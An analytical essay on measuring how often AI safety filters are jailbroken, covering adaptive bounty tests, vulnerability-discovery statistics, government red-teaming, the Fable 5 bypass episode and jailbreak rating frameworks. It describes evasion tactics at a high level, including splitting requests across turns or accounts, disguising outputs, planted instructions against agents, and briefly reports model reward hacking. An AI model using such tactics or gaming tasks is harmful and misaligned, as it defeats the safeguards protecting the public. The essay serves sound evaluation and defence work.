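Bypass rates usually rise when attackers can adapt their attacks to the filter, sometimes from zero to well over half. How much they rise depends on what the attackers know, how long they have and what they can earn. Researchers therefore need to report those conditions along with the results of an adaptive test.

### Why a static rate describes old attacks

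The bypass rate from a static test averages over all the attacks in the set, but a real attacker can keep only the ones that work.

Suppose a collection holds 200 attack methods, and a filter always stops 198 of them and never stops the other two. The static bypass rate is 1%. An attacker who tries the methods in random order needs 67 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then use it for every later request. Over 1,000 attempts, about 93% get through.

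Gaps of this kind also occur in real tests. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a model with an input and an output filter on a set of clearly harmful requests. An existing attack never succeeded, but an attack made for that pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, even though the filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) examined a dozen published defences and likewise report that stronger adaptive attacks get past such defences.

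Attacks from an adaptive test become static when someone reuses them on another system. Sharma and colleagues tested an improved version of their filters on a sample of the prompts that outsiders had written against the prototype. Fewer succeeded than against the prototype. They caution that this may not be representative, because nobody had written those prompts to target the improved version.

### What an adaptive test has to state

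Readers need to know six things about the attackers to interpret a report that "experts failed to break the filter", since the experts may have tried for an afternoon or a year.

The first factor is how much attackers know about the system. Sharma and colleagues told their participants that one filter would check their prompts and another would check the answers. An attacker without that information might spend days on prompts that could never work.

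Feedback helps people improve an attack by showing them which attempts came close. In the same campaign, most participants could submit a report, learn which of their answers had met the grading standard, and try once more, though they didn't see the scores. A criminal with no scientific training would get no such help, and might have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

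The *number of queries* limits how far an attacker can search, but its significance depends on what the attacker pays or risks with each one. People will send more speculative queries if they are free. On a live service, an attacker also risks suspension after repeated blocks, whereas participants in a test can usually continue.

Attackers' time and skill need separate figures. A hundred beginners working ten hours each and one specialist working 1,000 hours put in the same total hours, but only the specialist has time to develop a difficult idea and write software to pursue it.

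Pay affects who takes part and when they stop. Sharma and colleagues paid for any answer with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. They note that participants might have found stronger attacks if the rewards had encouraged them to.

Testers also have to decide who counts as an attacker. Sharma and colleagues counted a participant as active only after at least 15 queries and three blocks. This rule would exclude the most worrying attackers, those who got past the filters with fewer than three blocks.

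### Anthropic's tests in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested their filters both ways. In the automated test, they generated jailbreaks for ten questions about chemical weapons by combining published techniques, methods from their own earlier testing and changes to the text such as translation. They kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. The main result comes from 5,681 attempts that used techniques they had not used to vary the filters' training data. Some of these techniques were designed to get past filters.

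According to Anthropic's announcement of the study (2025), 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded with the filters on. No single technique got the model to answer all ten questions.

The 4.4% figure has a narrow margin of error for attacks of this kind, but the test covered only ten questions. The researchers had also tuned the filters' thresholds on the larger collection that these attacks came from, so the result may make the filters look slightly better than they are.

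The adaptive test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It ran for two months on the earlier prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 became active. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, one strategy that worked on all ten forbidden questions.

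Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Participants submitted 113 reports and earned about $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes. The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to at most six of the questions, even with all of that person's reports combined.

The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours per active participant, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours for the total. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours uses the lower end of that interval. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on hours that participants reported themselves. The prototype was also very strict, refusing 44% of ordinary traffic.

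One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a deployment fault that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output filter fired. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the filters, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifiers. A test of the whole product should count it, because an attacker wouldn't care whether the filter or the deployment was at fault.

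Anthropic then opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and set eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another to be borderline, because it required feeding the model parts of an answer. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

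| | Bounty on the prototype | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, with one retry | Automatic grading during the attack |
| Largest advertised prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic announced prizes on the third day of the demonstration, and all four successes came after that. The money may have attracted better attackers or led people to work longer, but by then they had also had more time to learn.

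The announcement gives 339 as both the number of people who attacked the system and the number who passed the first question. The count therefore seems to leave out everyone who failed that question, so 4 in 339 is not the share of all attackers who succeeded.

The bounty's zero universal jailbreaks and the demonstration's one are statistically compatible. If attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The bounty's result was therefore not strong evidence that universal jailbreaks didn't exist, and the difference between the two results doesn't show that the demonstration's filters were weaker.

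Anthropic points out that the demonstration favoured attackers in two ways. The automatic grader gave them quick feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filters, then updated the filters. Real attackers have advantages too, such as being able to work for longer than a week and keep a successful method secret.

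### Should only universal jailbreaks count?

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, objected on his blog that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still reveal a concerning gap. The bounty found such gaps. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, but only four contained such answers to the hardest.

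Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they are mainly worried about people without expertise, who would need reliable help with many steps. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance, based on their most successful participant, of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting every answer is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, for a process with ten steps and 22% for one with three.

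The argument is weaker for an attacker who already knows most of the process and needs one missing detail. It also assumes that the steps are equally hard and that a failed step stays failed, though an attacker could retry it with another jailbreak. Reporting how many questions each attack got answered would help readers on both sides of this disagreement.

### Why Anthropic replaced the separate filters

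Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material, so the input filter missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output filter didn't flag it.

An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, makes both tricks harder. A scattered request tends to become visible once the model starts to answer, because the model has to put the pieces back together. Cunningham and colleagues had their existing input filter read the answer as well, without any special training.

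This raised the filters' computing cost by about 50%, so the next version had two stages. A small classifier, about a third the size of the main one, read every exchange and sent roughly 10% to the main classifier. If the main classifier costs one unit per exchange, the small one's share of the total is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+0.10}\approx 77\%$$

Most of the computing therefore went on the first check. In the final system, a probe does that check with almost no computing. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and its score also counts towards the final decision on those exchanges. Computing per exchange falls from 0.433 units to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that the researchers report.

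### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by the number of *high-risk vulnerabilities* that paid attackers found per query. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries |
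|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and second classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

This *discovery rate* of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is not a bypass rate, because many of the other queries may have got past the filters without producing enough harmful detail, and others were steps towards the successful attack. Once somebody has found a vulnerability, they can use it repeatedly, and the discovery rate doesn't show how often it would work.

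The ranking looks clear, but the counts are very small. Anthropic's summary of the research says that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half, which rests on 13 vulnerabilities against 2. Suppose both systems were equally easy to break and each vulnerability were an independent event. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. The chance that it would have had two or fewer is

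$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx 0.25$$

A gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The same one-sided test gives p-values of 0.11 for the two classifiers in sequence and 0.15 for the final system, each compared with the separate filters. None of the three results is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

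The final system's observed rate is 27% of the rate for the separate filters, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from below 1% to about 180%, so the data are compatible with either a huge improvement or a system that is easier to break.

Combining the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a one-sided test against the separate filters gives a p-value of about 0.045. But this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, and the vulnerabilities may not be independent. If one person found several of the 13 by varying a single idea, there were fewer than 13 separate discoveries.

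Anthropic would need to find roughly 54 vulnerabilities across the two systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate. At these rates, that would take about 1.9 million queries on each system.

More queries wouldn't remove the other differences between the tests. The protected models changed, although Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the filters provide most of the protection. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers practice questions with the grading rubrics, and raised the largest reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped or encouraged attackers, which would make the newer systems look weaker than they are.

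Other changes could have had the opposite effect. The company stopped deducting attackers' queries from a limited credit, so they could send more speculative queries for each vulnerability they found. That lowers the discovery rate even if the filter is no better. The researchers also counted only queries from users whom the filters blocked more than 5% of the time. This sensibly excludes people using the free access for ordinary work, but it makes the number of queries in the denominator depend on the filter being tested.

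In the first comparison, the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output filter it replaced, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers catch more jailbreaks. Part of any improvement may therefore come from size rather than from reading the request and answer together.

### Hours to discovery

The paper also reports how long successful attackers said they had worked. Four universal jailbreaks against the separate filters took 27 hours on average, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-classifier system took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the final system took 30 hours.

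Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries. Even if the final system and the system with 13 discoveries had the same distribution of discovery times, the final system's single time would exceed the shortest of the 13 with a probability of about 93%.

Discovery times also leave out the attackers who failed. In total, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. With only one discovery, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, so we can be 95% confident that attackers like these would find no more than about one per 580 hours on average.

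Different attackers might do much better. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system with automated tools and a great deal of effort. None of the bounty's 569,000 queries had produced an attack that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Cunningham and colleagues present the same system as the finished one and write in the abstract that the bounty demonstrated protection against universal jailbreaks, but the bounty showed only that its own participants hadn't found one.

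The rate at which vulnerabilities were discovered in the final system is not clearly lower than for the two-classifier system the experts broke. If the two rates were the same, testers would have found one vulnerability or none in the final system about half the time. Its design may well be stronger, but these counts don't show whether it would resist the same experts.

### Tests by governments and other outsiders

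The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covered by UKTN (2025), that it has found one for every system it has tested. With those jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

Bypassing safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert work on one leading system and over seven hours on another released six months later. If both systems were equally hard to bypass and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first, as it did here, only about 2% of the time. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, although the institute may have picked this pair because the contrast was large.

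The two times also measure different kinds of work, because an already public weakness was enough to break the first system, while the second required a new jailbreak. Much of the gain may have come from blocking known methods. Blocking them is still useful, because a beginner can copy a public jailbreak much more easily than invent one.

Progress was uneven. The institute usually found jailbreaks much faster outside biology, even on the same model, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, the head of the institute's red team says that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak.

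The team later needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May. The seven hours in the earlier report aren't directly comparable because they concerned biology. Expert hours may also become harder to interpret as testers automate the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

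The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK institute and the research non-profit FAR.AI have also attacked versions of Anthropic's new filters. Cunningham and colleagues thank all three but give no figures from their tests.

FAR.AI measures the cost of an attack in dollars. In July 2026, it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

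| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Attackers' skill greatly affected how often their attacks were universal. If each universal jailbreak is a separate attack, 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%.

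The cost given as "above $14,200" could be lower. If the unsuccessful search cost that much, it would still have failed 5% of the time against a model with an average cost of only about $4,700. Even that lower figure is 17 times the cost for Gemini and about 80 times the cost for Grok, so the gap between the two pairs of models holds for this set of techniques.

FAR.AI also defines "universal" more loosely. It counts an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while Anthropic's bounties required success on all of them. An attack that got answers to seven of eight questions would be universal under FAR.AI's rule, but Anthropic would call it a high-risk vulnerability.

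FAR.AI tested only known techniques, so new ones might still work on the two models that resisted them. An undated article reposted on the Russian platform MirTesen says the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol for requests to find and exploit software flaws. The source is weak, but the claim is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because specialists can invent attacks that work even when all the published ones fail.

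## What harm can occur that a bypass rate does not count?

A bypass rate counts single attempts that testers have labelled as attacks. It leaves out harm from requests that look innocent one at a time, subjects that no filter covers, actions that a model takes through software, and work that the company's policy allows. It also gives every bypass the same weight, even if the attacker could have got the same answer elsewhere.

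### Tasks split into harmless parts

Neither the bypass rate nor the false-positive rate measures harm that comes from combining the answers to individually harmless questions. Suppose an attacker breaks a forbidden task into 40 questions, each of which a student might ask. A filter that reads them one at a time should let them all through. In a test, each question would count as harmless, so blocking some of them would raise the filter's false-positive rate and leave its bypass rate unchanged.

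When an attack takes place within one conversation, testers can count the whole conversation as a single attempt. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites Microsoft's research on Crescendo, a many-turn attack that could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. But a conversation is too small a unit if the attacker opens a new one for each question. Testers then need to know the share of accounts on which an attacker finishes the task before the company stops them.

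An attacker's chance of being suspended also depends on how many accounts they have. Suppose a filter has a 10% chance of flagging each of an attacker's 40 questions, independently of the others, and the company suspends an account at its third flag. An attacker who asks all 40 from one account has a 78% chance of suspension. If the attacker instead asks four questions from each of ten accounts, the chance of losing at least one account is about 4%. The filter's expected bypass rate is 90% in both cases.

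Some organisations may be able to run far more than ten accounts. Techzine mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Alibaba amassed tens of thousands of illicit accounts to train its own model on Claude's answers. That would be copying rather than an attack with a weapon. If the allegation is true, most of the individual requests may have been unremarkable, and Anthropic could have found the operation only by linking the accounts. A test would have to measure the whole campaign, which an outside tester would struggle to do because only the company can see the payment details, network addresses and timing that link the accounts.

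When an attacker divides a task between several companies' models, no single company can see the whole task. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the ecosystem's security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach. An attacker blocked on Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5 next, given the gap between models described in the previous section. A low bypass rate on one model therefore prevents harm only if weaker models can't do the same job.

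### Subjects that no filter covers

Testers often choose their forbidden questions from the same list of subjects that the filter's developers used. In a July 2026 description of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic lists several related subjects as out of scope, including scams without malware, automated purchasing and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. The company has separate filters for some of these and doesn't consider others harmful. A test of the cybersecurity filters would leave all of them out.

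If $c$ is the share of misuse attempts on subjects that some filter covers, and $b$ is the bypass rate on those subjects, the rate over all misuse attempts is

$$b_{\text{all}}=c\,b+(1-c)$$

because everything on an uncovered subject passes. With a bypass rate of 2% and coverage of 70%, the overall rate is 31.4%. Halving the bypass rate to 1% would lower this only to 30.7%, whereas extending the same filter to half of the uncovered subjects would lower it to 16.7%. The difficulty is that nobody knows $c$, since the company has no filter looking for the attempts it would need to count.

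Specialists in a particular harm can test whether models give useful help with it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* reports on a pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, built by Tech Against Terrorism. The testers asked models to help malicious actors prepare terrorist activity, with the usual safeguards in place, and almost one-third of the answers gave meaningful *uplift*, or help that would advance the plan. According to the article, the agreements between AI companies and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and officials only assume that terrorist misuse falls under one of these.

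The one-third figure is an average over models, and it is closer to an end-to-end success rate than to a bypass rate because it includes the effect of the models' own refusals. It is useful here because the people who wrote the questions started from what terrorists might want rather than from a company's list of filtered subjects.

### Harm through tools

An *agent* is a model that can act through software, for example by browsing the web, sending email or running code. It can cause harm even when the user's request is innocent, because an outsider may have planted instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The input filter was right to pass the user's request, so the bypass rate for jailbreaks does not count the attack.

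The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) measures how often these planted instructions work in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, says that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, those figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack.

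Harm can also occur without an attacker. The tracker also measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Gray Swan found rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for several OpenAI and Anthropic models, while iAfrica reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faking a test result doesn't involve a forbidden subject, so a filter trained on those subjects has nothing to detect.

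For agents, the natural unit to count is the completed task. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the AI security lab Irregular that gives a model a security goal on a real phone, database or network with its normal defences on. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints. A run succeeds completely if the model recovers a hidden flag or forces the system into a chosen state.

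Many runs end partway, and Irregular plants markers to detect partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser shouldn't be able to learn which other apps are installed, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. Graders credit this even if the model never reaches the goal. Real systems also change, so Irregular records the exact versions, goals and scoring rules for each evaluation.

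FrontierCyber measures what a model can do, not how well filters restrain it. A tester could adapt it by running the same tasks with the filters on and off and comparing how far the model got. This would count harm that builds up over hundreds of individually unremarkable commands, though the result would still depend on the agent's permissions. According to Kumari, Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone.

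### Requests that policy allows

A defender and a criminal would word many security requests the same way. Anthropic divides these requests into four categories for Fable 5. In the table, an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, or *vulnerability*.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Malware, ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
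| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

The system owner's permission separates a legitimate break-in test from a crime, and the filter can't verify that permission from the text of a request. Anthropic therefore intends to block the whole high-risk category until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. In the lower two categories, it accepts that some users will have bad intentions. If a criminal uses Fable 5 to find a simple flaw in someone else's program, the request is allowed, and a test that included it would count letting it through as a correct decision.

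To measure this harm, a tester would have to give two groups of similarly skilled people the same realistic goal. One group would make only permitted requests, and the other would use search engines and older models. The difference in how many people reach the goal would measure the harm the policy allows. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a request of roughly this kind.

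### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the public and had extensive safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive security programme, could use it.

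Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they essentially asked the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

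According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared its report with officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also contacted the administration. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a single company needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

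#### The government's case

Fortune (2026) reports that the administration acted over fears that users could circumvent the safeguards. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the model's capability matters more than the breadth of the bypass. A narrow bypass of a very capable model could be more useful to an attacker than a broad bypass of a weak one, especially if someone finds a way to widen the narrow one.

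Officials also objected to Anthropic's reaction. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the shutdown would not have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who oversees export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He added that the government does its own assessments of frontier models through CAISI. Anthropic had complained that the June letter gave no specific details of the concern.

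#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers almost nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

The company also objected to the standard the order seemed to imply. In its June statement, it said that it suspected no provider could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over one narrow finding would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It had instead tried to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. Testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before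 launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

#### How strong is each case?

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the most the technique could have extracted from Fable 5, because finding easy flaws doesn't show whether the technique would also find difficult ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level ability, but doesn't describe how it looked for one.

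The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The company's first statement mentioned only the discovery of known, minor vulnerabilities. Its later account included the exploit but described the reported behaviour as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic's July categories list exploit development as high-risk dual use, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the filters should have stopped this answer, even though a much weaker model could have written it. A bypass rate would count the failure but would not measure how little the attacker gained from it.

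The government's case is harder to assess because its evaluation isn't part of the public exchange. Kessler said other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and hadn't needed to. Members of both parties questioned this approach, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. An earlier congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), had called the order a significant new use of export-control powers.

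#### The return

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

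According to Cyber Security News (2026), Lutnick based the withdrawal on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release models, and disclose malicious activity involving either model. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic doesn't meet these commitments or circumstances change.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter flags a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

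The 99% is a static result for one known technique, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether it tried other ways of asking for the same thing. The company acknowledges that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Some increase was almost unavoidable, since the technique was to ask for code repairs.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it gives an attacker

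Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the bypass was. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a first version of its *Jailbreak Rating Framework*, which applies to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

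The Forum scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four factors. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
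| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The final rating, from low to critical, is based on the sum of the severity and likelihood scores. Capability gain also limits how far the other factors can lower or raise the rating, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new can't be rated high just because it is easy to use.

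Two invented cases show why this rule matters. The first is a popular prompt that gets a model to write a simple program for flooding a website with traffic. The prompt can't be adapted to anything else, and criminals can already buy such attacks as a service. The second is a method that a well-funded team found after months of work. It needs an expert to steer it and usually fails, but when it works, the model will find new vulnerabilities and write malware as if it had no safeguards.

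| | Common but trivial | Rare but serious |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that pass the filter | 90% | 2% |
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 6 | 6 |

On bypass rate alone, the trivial prompt looks 45 times worse than the serious method. A plain sum makes the two equal. If capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating, the trivial prompt stays at the bottom of the scale and the serious method can't fall that low. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the cut-offs between ratings, so the serious method's exact rating is uncertain. A zero means that a company's ordinary policies and security ratings are enough to deal with the trivial prompt, not that the company should ignore it.

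Anthropic had published a similar draft in July. It also uses four factors and adds up their scores to give a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the company had no way to fix the problem soon.

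Other scoring systems reward different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that collects reports of flaws in AI models, uses a weighted average:

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,V+0.15\,M+0.30\,R+0.30\,F)$$

$V$ and $M$ are the shares of companies and models affected, $R$ is the share of subjects to which the attack can be adapted, and $F$ is the fidelity of the answers. Suppose the trivial prompt works on every model but only one subject, which sets $R$ to 0, while the serious method works on every subject but only one company in five and one model in ten. If both have full fidelity, the trivial prompt scores 7.0 and the serious method scores 6.65. The formula does not account for what the attacker could have done without the jailbreak.

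#### The moving baseline

In both the Forum's and Anthropic's versions, capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have received a high severity level, but one that finds it today would get 0 because every scanner detects it.

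That makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. It is less suitable for tracking total risk, because a jailbreak's score also falls when a competitor releases a model that gives the same help freely. The attacker can then do just as much damage as before, but no jailbreak's score includes it. FAR.AI found wide differences between companies, so the least protected capable model could set the baseline for the others.

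The score also depends on a judgement of how much a jailbreak helps, which requires security experts and a fair comparison with other tools. Two honest teams could score the Amazon technique differently if one rated the answers in the report and the other rated the best answers the technique might produce.

Anthropic first outlined its four factors on 30 June, when it announced Fable 5's return. Techzine criticised that outline for letting one company write rules that could lock in the whole industry, doubted that Chinese developers would follow them, and noted that OpenAI was not among the partners. The Forum's version has broader backing, since OpenAI is a member, but AI companies still wrote it to judge their own products. Tom's Hardware calls the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's July draft, but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the framework. Resilient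 Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* called Anthropic's proposal a significant development for security practitioners.

The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

### After a bypass

A company can still limit the damage after an attack gets past its filters. It can review stored conversations to find what the filters missed, suspend the accounts involved, and train or adjust a filter to block the method. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that its staff can study jailbreaks. If an attacker spread a task over three months, the company would never have the whole task on record at once unless it kept suspicious conversations for more than 30 days.

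How quickly the company does this can matter more than the bypass rate. If attackers make $n$ attempts a day, a share $b$ of them pass, and the company takes $T$ days to find and close the gap, the number that pass in the meantime is

$$n\,b\,T$$

At 500 attempts a day, a filter that misses 1% and takes 60 days to repair lets through 300 attempts before the repair, while one that misses 5% but takes 4 days lets through 100. These totals assume a steady number of attempts and a repair that closes the gap completely. Attempts may rise sharply once somebody publishes the method, so the first few days after publication matter most.

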